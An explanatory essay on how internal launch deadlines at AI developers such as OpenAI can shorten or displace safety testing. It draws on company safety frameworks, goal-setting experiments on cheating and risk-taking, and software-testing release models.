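# Internal Launch Deadlines and Safety Shortcuts at AI Developers

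## Launch dates and safety sign-off at AI developers

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan their work around internal milestones, which are dates they set themselves for finishing each stage. They set dates for finishing a training run, for having a demonstration ready, and for releasing a new model to the public, which is the launch date.

The same companies have promised to test their most capable systems, called frontier models, for dangerous abilities, and to put protections in place before release. Nobody knows beforehand how long this will take, because a test that finds a problem creates more work. If the launch date doesn't move, people come under schedule pressure, a push to finish on time even when the work needs longer. The company may then take a safety shortcut, which means dropping, shortening, downgrading, postponing or overruling safety work it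 had said it would do.

### From training to release

Developing a frontier model starts with pretraining. Engineers run huge amounts of text, code and images through a neural network and gradually adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of the data well. A run can occupy a large data centre for months. The company has to reserve the chips well ahead, and idle chips cost money, so it schedules the start and expected end of the run early.

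Later training makes this predictor useful. The model first learns from examples of good answers supplied by people and other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A team can nearly always train a little longer, so in practice it often stops because of a deadline.

Safety gates are points at which work must stop until the model meets stated safety conditions. Their timing depends on the company's safety framework, its published policy on which tests and safeguards each level of model capability requires. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels. A model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, also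 needs them during development. For models below Critical, the strongest gate therefore came at the end of the process, close to the launch date.

That began to change in 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework and introducing safeguards earlier in development. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave a model the Critical rating for the first time, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI offered this as an early guideline and was still working on a framework to codify it.

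Employees at AI developers use a model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). During research, the model is isolated from the internet. In internal deployment, it can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk. The review before internal deployment therefore tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend and whether they can monitor it. Customers are not waiting for internal deployment, and a company can change its date without outsiders noticing.

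Internal use can also expose problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused staff access to a model after internal use revealed such problems.

Developers run evaluations throughout this process, most intensively before release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, used to judge its risks. Some evaluations measure dangerous skills, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Others assess how the model behaves. For these, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test sets, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

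How long testing takes depends partly on what it finds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, describes testing that begins with quick, largely standard evaluations. These can help rule out that a model has reached a new risk level. To check the findings, the company may add slower work, including attacks by human experts and resource-intensive tests by outside organisations. The models that raise the most concern are therefore likely to need the most time, and this may become clear only after testing starts. OpenAI also treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users later find better ways of drawing them out, so a hurried test tends to underestimate what the model can do.

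Engineers then add or adjust safeguards, such as classifiers (smaller programs that detect and block dangerous requests), limits on who gets access, and monitoring of use. Each safeguard needs its own testing, and engineers must rework any that fail.

The next step is sign-off, the recorded decision by a named person or body that the model has passed a safety gate. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, though this division of power differs between companies. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, the governance framework forbids deployment until further measures reduce it.

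Release is the last step and the one with the most outside commitments. By then the company may have booked an event, briefed customers and set aside servers. It usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, and it keeps watching for misuse afterwards.

Other developers follow a broadly similar order. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found commitments on when to run evaluations (during training, before deployment and after it), conditions for halting development, and oversight. The policies differ in detail.

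### Where the dates come from

Deadlines can come from inside or outside a company. Research leaders may choose a month for a demonstration to give several teams a shared target. Outside pressure may also set the date, such as when a rival is about to release a comparable model, investors expect progress before they commit more money, a large customer's contract depends on a feature, or a law requires a document by a certain day.

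External dates usually reach engineers as internal deadlines. Suppose executives expect a competitor to launch in mid-May. They schedule their own launch for the first week of May, the communications team books an event, and project managers count backwards from the launch to divide the remaining weeks among the groups. The people who run the evaluations receive a launch date, perhaps without an explanation. A guess about another company is now an internal milestone, and the event stays on the calendar even if the competitor slips to June.

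Who can move a launch date depends on why it was set. If the date rests on a guess about a rival, the chief executive can move it, though the company will lose some attention. A date set by contract can move if the customer agrees to wait, but the executive cannot change a statutory deadline. Managers who say that a launch date is fixed may mean any of these.

Law does less to hurry launches than the word "deadline" suggests. The time limits in OpenAI's governance framework concern documents: at least one assessment of the framework every 12 months, publication of material changes within 30 days, and a decision every six months on whether to update the safety report for its most capable models. None of them requires a release. However, OpenAI considers an update to a model's report unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

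OpenAI's leaders acknowledge competition more openly than any other outside pressure. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki call the incentives around commercial and national competition "hard to escape". Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has also allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked this clause to growing pressure on commercial developers to deploy quickly. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are demanding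 on paper, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

### The automated research intern

Companies rarely publish their internal milestones. OpenAI did so in October 2025, when Altman said on a livestream that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Altman said OpenAI thought the September date was "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. A report from the time, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, says the company was internally "tracking toward" it. Outsiders had reason to pay attention. On the day it announced the goal, OpenAI also completed a restructuring that gave it new ways to raise capital, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern,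 Plans $1.4T Compute Push* covered the goal alongside a $1.4 trillion plan for computing power. This doesn't show that investors asked for the date, but it does show how a company's own target can become something others expect of it.

By July 2026, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had said in an interview for The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* that GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, was preferable to a human research intern for most tasks.

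On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal for an AI intern "according to our measurements". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under a person's direction, including some that would occupy a skilled researcher for several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out a series of actions on their own) were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. But over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

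Later figures were also mixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks about running models. These figures do not contradict the announcement, because an intern works under direction and nobody expects one to succeed every time. But OpenAI chose the date, supplied a definition with no required success rate, and took the measurements. Such a milestone is easier to meet on time than one with a required success rate that somebody else checks.

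In the summer before the announcement, after a security incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run remained on hold. Other research continued. When OpenAI put extra restrictions on Astra in August, the computing power it gave to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week, and about 85% of what Astra lost went to other models. A company can therefore stop work on one model and still make progress towards a broader goal, which may partly explain why OpenAI kept to its September date.

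### Forms of shortcut

A safety shortcut can occur at any stage between training and release. These are the main forms, with invented examples:

- **A test dropped.** A company plans to check whether its model helps novices with dangerous biology, and launches without running the check.
- **A test shortened.** Outside testers get four days with a model when the plan gave them three weeks.
- **A finding downgraded.** Testers describe a weakness as a reason to delay, and the final report lists it as something to watch.
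- **A threshold changed.** A month before launch, the company raises the score at which stronger safeguards apply.
- **A recommendation overruled.** The safety group asks for further evaluation, and executives approve the release anyway.
- **A report published late.** The model goes on sale in March and its system card appears in April.

Shortened testing is the best-known safety shortcut, largely because OpenAI employees complained about the testing of GPT-4o in 2024. Changed thresholds are harder to judge, because companies also revise their rules for good reasons. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its safety framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that it would address persuasion through rules for model behaviour,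 limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In its later governance framework, OpenAI lists harmful manipulation but says that monitoring after deployment may address it better than evaluations before deployment. That position is defensible, since influence campaigns show up in how people use a model. The change also leaves less to finish before a launch, but we can't tell from either point why OpenAI made it.

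OpenAI introduced more automated testing in 2025 because it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and evaluations had to keep up. The pace of releases therefore influenced the design of the tests. Whether safety suffered depends on what the automated tests replaced. OpenAI said it would also keep its in-depth expert studies.

### Did the date cause it?

A tight schedule and a missing test can occur together by coincidence. It helps to ask who set the date and whether it could have moved before blaming it. If executives chose a launch date and could have postponed it without much difficulty, they decided to keep it and are responsible for the consequences. OpenAI's research intern goal had this kind of date. The company chose September 2026, and no published account mentions a contract or law that would have prevented it from choosing December.

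Identifying a safety shortcut requires a record of the safety work a company planned, such as a dated test plan or a published framework, to compare with what it did. A company that promised little safety work will appear to have taken few shortcuts. For the research intern, the public record contains no safety plan tied to the goal itself. It does contain the general framework and the extra work OpenAI did over the summer: stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of good behaviour during training.

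The hardest thing to establish is whether the launch date was the reason safety work was left undone. The best evidence is messages from the time, particularly a request for more time and the reply to it, followed by testimony from the people involved. If the company finished the work soon after launch, that is also some evidence, because it suggests the company still thought the work was worth doing. There may be other explanations, such as a test proving uninformative or the only person able to run it leaving. It is useful to ask whether the company would have done the work if the launch had been a month later.

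On the public evidence, the September 2026 goal does not meet this standard. OpenAI slowed the training of its most advanced models only weeks before the deadline, and no document or witness has linked the goal to a dropped or weakened safety measure. Most of that evidence comes from OpenAI, however, which has not published the internal schedules that would show what its teams gave up to meet the date. Even with the goal met, Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote on the weekend of the announcement that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

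## What experiments show about overly ambitious goals

Companies set themselves deadlines partly because targets make people work harder, and research supports this. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham spent decades comparing people given a specific, difficult goal with people told only to do their best. The first group usually performed better, because a specific goal focuses attention and a difficult one keeps people working for longer. Even *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), which criticizes goal setting, calls the results clear across hundreds of experiments on four continents.

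However, Locke and Latham wrote in a 2006 review that performance rises with the difficulty of a goal as long as people want to reach it, are able to, and have no conflicting goals. In the weeks before a model's release, the last condition often doesn't hold, because meeting the launch date and running the safety tests require the same people at the same time.

Ordóñez and colleagues, four business school professors, compare goal setting to a prescription drug that works but has side effects that need monitoring. Their evidence is much stronger for some side effects than for others.

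### Narrowed attention

People with a goal tend to neglect whatever the goal leaves out. In a 1990 experiment by Staw and Boettger, students proofread a paragraph, supposedly for a college brochure, that contained grammatical mistakes and glaring mistakes of content. Students told only to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given an explicit goal of correcting the grammar or the content. Even if the students with explicit goals were simply following instructions, the result is relevant to engineers, who also follow instructions when a manager sets a deadline.

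A 1992 experiment by Gilliland and Landis more closely resembled the situation before a launch. Participants did a stock-picking task with one goal for quantity and another for quality. When both goals were difficult, they sacrificed quality to reach the quantity goal. Ordóñez and colleagues suggest that people may favour goals that are easier to achieve and measure.

They also cite the well-known video in which viewers counting basketball passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. That is good evidence about visual attention during a short film, but little evidence of what a department neglects over several months. Another study they cite found that firms issuing frequent quarterly earnings reports tended to invest less in research and development. Those firms may have differed from the others in many ways, so the reports may not be the cause.

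The best-known example given by Ordóñez and colleagues is the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford developed in the late 1960s to win back customers from foreign manufacturers. In their account, the Ford executive Lee Iacocca wanted a car "under 2000 pounds and under $2,000", on sale in 1970. To keep to the schedule, managers at many levels signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed. One of these checks concerned the fuel tank, which sat behind the rear axle with less than ten inches of crush space, so the car could catch fire in a collision. When Ford discovered the hazard, its executives calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a repair. Ordóñez and colleagues put the deaths from Pinto fires at 53.

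The Ford account describes almost exactly the safety shortcut people worry about in AI launches. But Ordóñez and colleagues give no source for it, and Ford had set targets for weight and price along with the deadline. Even if every detail is right, nobody can tell from the account how much of the harm the deadline caused.

### Risk-taking and the simulated airline

A goal can also make a gamble look attractive. Suppose someone needs 100 points and can either take a certain 90 or toss a coin for 100 or 60. The certain 90 is better on average, but only the coin toss offers a chance of reaching the goal. Larrick, Heath and Wu found that people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier gambles and strategies than people with easier or vaguer ones. In negotiation experiments, ambitious goals caused more talks to end without a deal.

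The real cases that Ordóñez and colleagues describe fit the theory, but they are less convincing because they were chosen because they ended badly. In 1976, the chairman of the bank Continental Illinois announced that within five years its lending would match that of any other bank. The bank bought risky loans from smaller banks, many borrowers defaulted, and the government had to rescue it. Their other case is the 1996 deaths on Mount Everest, where two expert guides pressed on towards the summit with their clients.

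In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) found the same flaw in the case for stretch goals, which are targets that seem impossible to reach with present methods and resources. Many consultants recommend these goals, citing companies that succeeded with them. Gary and colleagues ran two experiments to see what happens to everyone else.

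Players managed a simulated start-up airline. Each quarter they decided on aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing spending and the scope of service. If an airline grew faster than its staff could handle, its quality fell and it then lost customers. Everyone began with the same resources and the simulation had no element of chance, so any difference in profit came from the players' decisions. They ran the airline three times, for ten simulated years each time, and the researchers analysed the third attempt.

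The researchers randomly gave each team or player a moderate or a stretch goal for total profit. They based the moderate goal on the middle result in earlier trials and the stretch goal on a result that only the top tenth had reached, which made the stretch goal very hard but less extreme than the "impossible" targets consultants talk about. In the first experiment, 134 managers on an executive MBA course played in small teams with a goal of either $60 million or $315 million. Of the 50 teams, 39 produced usable results. In the second experiment, 59 university students played alone and earned money for meeting their targets.

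The typical team with a stretch goal did badly, with a median profit of $6 million, though a few very successful teams pulled the mean up to $144 million. For teams with the moderate goal, the median and mean were both between $112 million and $120 million. The students, by contrast, had a higher median under the stretch goal than under the moderate one ($185 million against $138 million), as well as a higher mean ($362 million against $149 million). None of these differences was statistically significant. With groups this small, the experiments could easily have missed a real benefit or harm, so they do not show that stretch goals make no difference to typical performance.

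Stretch goals had a much clearer effect on the spread of results. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary around the mean, was $219 million among the managers' teams with a stretch goal and $113 million among those with a moderate one. Among the students, it was $527 million with a stretch goal and $115 million with a moderate one. Only 19% of the teams and 13% of the students with a stretch goal reached it or came close.

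Questionnaires in the second experiment help to explain this. Before the final attempt, students with the stretch goal planned to take more risk than those with the moderate goal, with average scores of 6.2 and 4.4. The two groups had started with similar commitment to their goals, but by then the stretch group's commitment had fallen to 4.0, against 6.1 for the moderate group. Students with the stretch goal also made more abrupt changes of strategy. Some of these gambles produced large gains. Many players set themselves a lower target, and those close to bankruptcy concentrated on avoiding it.

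Gary and colleagues point out that an investor with many companies may accept such odds, because one enormous success can pay for many failures. This reasoning is harder to apply to safety, since several harmless releases do not cancel out a harmful one. However, the simulation gave players only a profit goal and no safety work to neglect.

### Lying about a near miss

The evidence on dishonesty comes mainly from a word puzzle. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates seven one-minute rounds to make as many words as they could from seven letters, with new letters each round. They told 57 students only to do their best. They gave another 44 a goal of nine words a round, set at the 90th percentile of an earlier trial. The remaining 53 had the same goal and could earn $2 each time they reached it.

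Afterwards the students marked their own work. They had dictionaries and at least 25 minutes, and for each round they ticked a box to say whether they had made nine or more valid words. Students in the paid group took their earnings from an envelope of dollar bills and returned the rest. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, which made it seem that nobody could catch a lie. But every student had received a different set of letters in an extra final round, so the researchers could match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning the student's name.

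| Group | Students | Overstated at least once | Claimed nine words after making eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds (15%) |
| Goal of nine words | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds (34%) |
| Goal of nine words, with $2 reward | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds (48%) |

Students were most likely to lie when they had narrowly missed their goal. Those with a goal who admitted some failures and lied about others averaged 5.0 words in the honest rounds and 7.5 in the dishonest ones. Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people find a small lie easier to justify and a narrow failure more painful to admit than a wide one.

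Careless counting does not explain the pattern, because careless students would also have understated their results. Students in the do-your-best group overstated and understated about equally often, but students with goals were clearly more likely to overstate. The paid students could have taken as much money as they liked, yet only one took a dollar for a round that the student had admitted missing. The others who took too much first recorded a success they had not achieved.

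Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is good evidence that a goal can cause people to lie. It is weaker evidence of how often, because the percentages in the table correspond to only 6, 10 and 16 students. Schweitzer and colleagues also used one-sided statistical tests, which make it easier for a predicted difference to count as significant. With the more usual two-sided test, the difference between the unpaid goal and "do your best" would miss the standard 5% threshold, but the difference between the paid goal and "do your best" would still meet it. The paid goal group overstated more than the unpaid goal group, but that gap could be due to chance.

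Most students told the truth throughout, including about 70% of the paid group. The goals did not significantly improve performance, with groups averaging between 5.5 and 6.2 valid words, perhaps because one minute left little time for extra persistence to help.

*Goals Gone Wild* also describes company scandals. In the early 1990s, Sears set its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they charged customers for unnecessary work. This is stronger evidence than the Pinto case because the chairman of Sears, Edward Brennan, conceded that the goal-setting process had "created an environment where mistakes did occur". But the staff had also been on commission, so the quota may not have been the only cause. At the disk drive maker Miniscribe, employees shipped bricks to customers to meet shipping targets.

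### Learning and culture

When a task is complex and unfamiliar, a specific target can stop people from trying other ways of doing it. Ordóñez and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with such targets learned less or performed worse than people who simply did their best. In one, a performance goal interfered with learning in an air traffic control simulation. Locke and Latham describe the same experiment, and for complex tasks they recommend "learning goals", such as finding several good strategies, instead of a required score. Both sides of the dispute therefore accept this side effect, at least for some tasks. This effect matters for evaluations because testers of a new model are partly trying to find out what to test.

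The argument about culture is the weakest. Ordóñez and colleagues "postulate" that aggressive goals create a climate in which unethical behaviour spreads. They draw on a theoretical paper by Barsky, who argues that goals make ethical problems harder to notice and easier to explain away. They also cite research suggesting that people who concentrate on their own goals help colleagues less. These claims are plausible, but they offer no experiment in which goals changed the culture of a real organisation.

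*Goal Missed, Self Hit* (Höpfner and Keith, 2021) reports two experiments in which people who missed a high, specific goal ended up with lower mood, self-esteem and motivation than people who reached it. This gives employees another reason not to admit that they will miss a deadline.

### The dispute with Locke and Latham

Locke and Latham replied in the same journal with *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009). They objected that the case against goals consisted largely of anecdotes and contained no new data, and that they had themselves been among the first to warn of possible dangers. On the word-puzzle experiment they wrote, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" The tone was unusually rough for a management journal. CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* quoted their advice to the four professors to "abandon their roles as reporters with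 an axe to grind".

Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, citing the experiments on risk, cheating and narrowed attention as causal evidence. They accepted that anecdotes cannot prove a cause but argued that they can show researchers where to look, comparing them to early reports of heart attacks among people taking the painkiller Vioxx. They also agreed that the cheating result was not typical, but said this was because goal researchers had seldom designed experiments in which participants could cheat.

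Locke and Latham were right that the company stories are weak evidence, and the rejoinder did not help by adding more. In one, General Motors executives wore pins with the number 29 while they pursued a 29% share of the American market with interest-free loans. Such a story shows only that a company had a target and then got into trouble. A fair test would also count the many companies that have targets and stay out of trouble.

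However, the objection does not hold for the laboratory studies of proofreading, gambling and word puzzles, which compared people with and without particular goals. Locke and Latham rely on the same kind of evidence for the benefits of goals. The complaint that *Goals Gone Wild* presented no new data is also weak, since it was a review for a journal that explains research to non-experts.

Latham and Locke's best question was whether the cheating result was typical, and in 2009 nobody could answer it. Ordóñez and colleagues were right that experiments provide no evidence about cheating if participants have no opportunity to cheat, but that only explains why the evidence was thin. Latham and Locke published a further response, *Science and Ethics*, that August, and the exchange in the journal did not settle the matter.

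### Later studies of goals and cheating

Some later experiments support the original result. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, a 2014 paper, reports an experiment in which participants had high, low, rising, falling or do-your-best goals over several rounds. The participants were again undergraduates, 159 in all, and the high goals produced more cheaters, according to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*. The researchers attributed this to the loss of self-control that comes from pursuing one hard goal after another. If they are right, a company that starts work on its next release the day after the last one has more reason to worry than a company with a single deadline.

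*Motivated to disengage* (2020) reports three studies, some of them in the field, on when high goals lead people to talk themselves out of their usual moral standards, which psychologists call moral disengagement. How a manager presents a goal also seems to matter. In experiments described in Science Trends' *How To Motivate Employee Performance Without Motivating Unethicality*, researchers gave everyone the same performance goal but told some participants that they cared more about learning than about the outcome. Those participants cheated substantially less.

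Other results are less supportive. In the 2022 experiment reported in *Managing in the new normal*, participants lied more in the second work session than in the first, but the type of goal made no difference. However, the tasks took about equally long under each type of goal, so the experiment barely tested hard goals against easy ones.

*Elucidating the associations between achievement goals and academic dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies with 19,787 participants, is less relevant than its title suggests. The "goals" are students' reasons for studying, such as wanting to learn or wanting to look capable. Most of the studies are correlational and rely on students to report their own cheating. The meta-analysis therefore cannot be used to determine whether a target set by somebody else causes dishonesty.

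In *Immoral goals*, Ordóñez and Welsh reviewed the studies linking goals to unethical behaviour and concluded that the effect is powerful. Ordóñez is a party to the dispute, and the mixed results suggest a more cautious reading. Hard goals can increase cheating when people report their own results and expect nobody to check, but the size of the increase seems to depend heavily on the setting.

### From word puzzles to launch dates

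Like the goals in these experiments, a launch date is specific and often difficult to meet, and everybody in the company can see whether the model went on sale that day. The safety standard is usually harder to measure. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires a model's safeguards to be adequate, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether they are. The stock-picking experiment suggests that when both goals are hard to meet, people will prioritize the one they can measure.

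The word puzzle results also support Schweitzer and colleagues' advice that managers be particularly vigilant when employees are close to a goal or a deadline. For an AI developer, this would mean being more suspicious of a model with one unfinished evaluation two days before launch than of one so far behind that everyone agrees to postpone it, because a small gap is easy to explain away.

In the puzzle experiment, a student who had made eight words could reach nine only by finding another word or by lying. A team, however, can always meet a launch date by leaving work out, and it may not have to lie. If the standard is "safe enough", the team can decide that the last test was never essential, and its members may sincerely believe this. The experiment measured false reports, so it probably misses the easiest way for a launch date to weaken safety work.

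Other differences suggest that the experiment overstates the risk at a company. The students were anonymous, worked alone for a minute at a time and harmed nobody by lying. Engineers leave records, have reputations to lose and work with colleagues who may object. Schweitzer and colleagues say that goals may not significantly increase unethical behaviour where people have to answer for specific results. Accountability varies by company, however, and a group that wants the launch and also runs the tests and reports the results is more like the students with their sealed boxes.

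The experimenters assigned the targets in both the word puzzle and the airline simulation, and Schweitzer and colleagues expect that people may behave differently with goals they set themselves. At an AI developer, executives set the launch date for the evaluation team, so the experiments describe the testers' position better than the executives'.

The percentages from these experiments can't be applied to AI launches. The 30% of paid students who overstated a result were playing for $2 a round, and nobody knows whether a launch worth billions of dollars would produce more dishonesty, or less because so many people are watching. Field data on real deadlines are a better guide to the size of the effect.

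## How a fixed launch date shortens safety testing

A fixed launch date can weaken safety work even when the testers are honest and careful. If a company does most of its safety testing at the end, every delay in earlier work leaves less time for testing.

Suppose a developer plans 20 weeks to build a model and 6 weeks to test it, with the launch at the end of week 26. If building takes 24 weeks and the launch date doesn't move, two weeks remain for testing. A 20% overrun in building would therefore cut testing time by two thirds, and a 30% overrun would eliminate it.

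The loss is so large because development is much longer than testing. In this plan, each 1% overrun in development uses up about 3.3% of the testing time. If the developer had planned only three weeks of testing, each 1% overrun would use up 6.7%, so a small delay removes a larger share of testing time at companies that plan less of it.

Ordinary software projects also often run short of time for testing. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers and concluded that time pressure occurs most often during testing and other quality checks, because testing is the last stage before release. Hurried development can also leave more defects for testers to find. In one project they describe, letting earlier dates slip increased the pressure because the final deadline did not move.

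AI developers can reduce the problem by testing checkpoints (intermediate versions of a model) while training continues, but the released model may behave differently. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report from April 2025, a former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Even if that is right, some work has to wait for the final version, such as checking that the finished safeguards work with it.

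### Why projects run late

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work took longer in the past. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. They argued that planners focus on the steps of the task in front of them and pay too little attention to how comparable tasks turned out. Outside observers tend to overestimate how long other people's work will take.

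The usual remedy is to base the schedule on how long similar projects took. If a company's last five models each took about 20% longer to build than planned, it should allow 24 weeks for a build planned at 20 and schedule the launch for week 30, which leaves six weeks for testing. This is harder for frontier models, because a company has built only a few of them and each new one may need tests that the previous one didn't.

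Kuutila and colleagues cite an estimate that 60–80% of software projects finish late. Derek Jones, who writes the software engineering blog *The Shape of Code*, says that about half of developers' estimates for individual tasks are too low. Projects can run late more often than individual tasks because a project has to wait for its slowest part. Suppose five teams must all finish before testing can start, and each has an even chance of finishing on time. If their delays are unrelated, the chance that all five finish on time is 1 in 32.

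Some schedule estimates are low because people want them to be. At one company that Kuutila and colleagues describe, engineers admitted that estimating had become guessing what managers and customers wanted to hear. Another study in their review lists external business deadlines and managers' failure to defend cautious estimates among the causes of unrealistic schedules. Hiring more people late in a project often doesn't help. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks observed in the 1970s that it makes a late software project later, because experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers.

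A company that fixes a launch date should therefore expect development to overrun and should decide beforehand what will give way when it does.

### What the lost weeks cost

In a simple model of discovery, testers are less likely to find a flaw when they have less time. Assume that an AI model has one dangerous flaw and that testers who haven't found it yet are equally likely to find it in any week. The chance that they still haven't found it shrinks by the same proportion each week. If the rate of discovery is b per week, that chance is exp(−bT) after T weeks, where exp is the exponential function. The chance that they have found it is 1 − exp(−bT), and the average time to discovery is 1/b weeks.

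The table uses three invented flaws. The middle one takes 8.7 weeks to find on average, so b is 0.115 per week.

| Average time to discovery | 1 week of testing | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 63% | 86% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 8.7 weeks | 11% | 21% | 50% | 95% |
| 52 weeks | 2% | 4% | 11% | 39% |

In the earlier example, the four-week delay cuts the chance of finding the middle flaw from 50% to 21%. Testers would still probably find the easy flaw, and they would probably have missed the hardest one even with the full six weeks. Shorter testing therefore causes the largest drop, in percentage points, in the chance of finding flaws of medium difficulty. The formula does not assume that flaws that are harder to find are less harmful.

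These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured b for dangerous flaws in frontier models. The middle figure, 8.7 weeks, is two months. A person quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* said testers of GPT-4 took that long to uncover dangerous capabilities, but a single case can't establish an average.

The constant rate is also a simplification, and it probably makes short tests look more effective than they are. Testers spend their first days setting up equipment and learning how the model behaves, so discoveries may start slowly. The software researcher Ohba found this pattern in ordinary programs, where testers sometimes can't find one fault until they have found another. With Ohba's S-shaped curve, adjusted so that six weeks still gives a 50% chance of discovery, two weeks gives an 11% chance, compared with 21%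 under a constant rate.

### How long to test

Each extra week of testing finds fewer problems than the week before, so a company that wants to release anything must stop at some point. In a 1980 paper on software release times, Okumoto and Goel worked out when to stop. Under their method, usually called the Goel-Okumoto model, the company tests for the length of time that minimizes total expected cost.

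Suppose a product has *a* faults that unlimited testing would eventually reveal, and testers find each one at rate *b*. After *T* weeks they can expect to have found *a*(1 − exp(−*bT*)) faults. Fixing a fault costs *c*1 before release and *c*2, which is larger, afterwards. Each week before release costs *c*3. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) point out in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* that *c*3 can include the cost of missing a delivery date as well as the cost of testing.

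If every remaining fault eventually comes to light after release, the total expected cost is:

C(T) = c1 × a(1 − exp(−bT)) + c2 × a exp(−bT) + c3 × T

After T weeks, testers are finding faults at a rate of ab exp(−bT) per week, and each discovery saves c2 − c1. More testing is worthwhile as long as the weekly saving is greater than the weekly cost. The best time to stop is when the two are equal:

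ab(c2 − c1) exp(−bT) = c3

Dividing both sides by ab(c2 − c1) and taking logarithms gives the best testing time:

T = (1/b) ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3]

For example, suppose a model has 10 faults, each costing $500,000 to fix before release and $4 million afterwards. A week of delay costs $1 million, and b is still 0.115. The best testing time is then about 12 weeks, and testers can expect to find 7.5 of the faults in that time.

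Now suppose executives set a launch date that no customer or rival cares about. Managers don't want to be seen missing it, so a week of delay feels to them like a $2 million cost. The formula now gives about 6 weeks of testing, in which testers can expect to find only 5 faults. The reduction is ln(2)/b, or 6 weeks, and depends only on how quickly testers find faults. Doubling the felt cost of delay therefore removes the same 6 weeks whether a fault costs thousands of dollars or billions, provided the best testing time was originally at least that long.

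If a week of delay really costs $1 million, launching six weeks earlier saves $6 million, but the faults missed in testing add about $8.7 million to the cost of repairs. The company itself therefore loses about $2.7 million in this example. If the felt cost doubled again, to $4 million a week, the recommended testing time would fall to less than half a day. At any higher felt cost it would be zero, as Awasthi and Chaudhary note. They also describe the opposite extreme, in which faults after release cost so much relative to the product's usefulness that the company should not release it.

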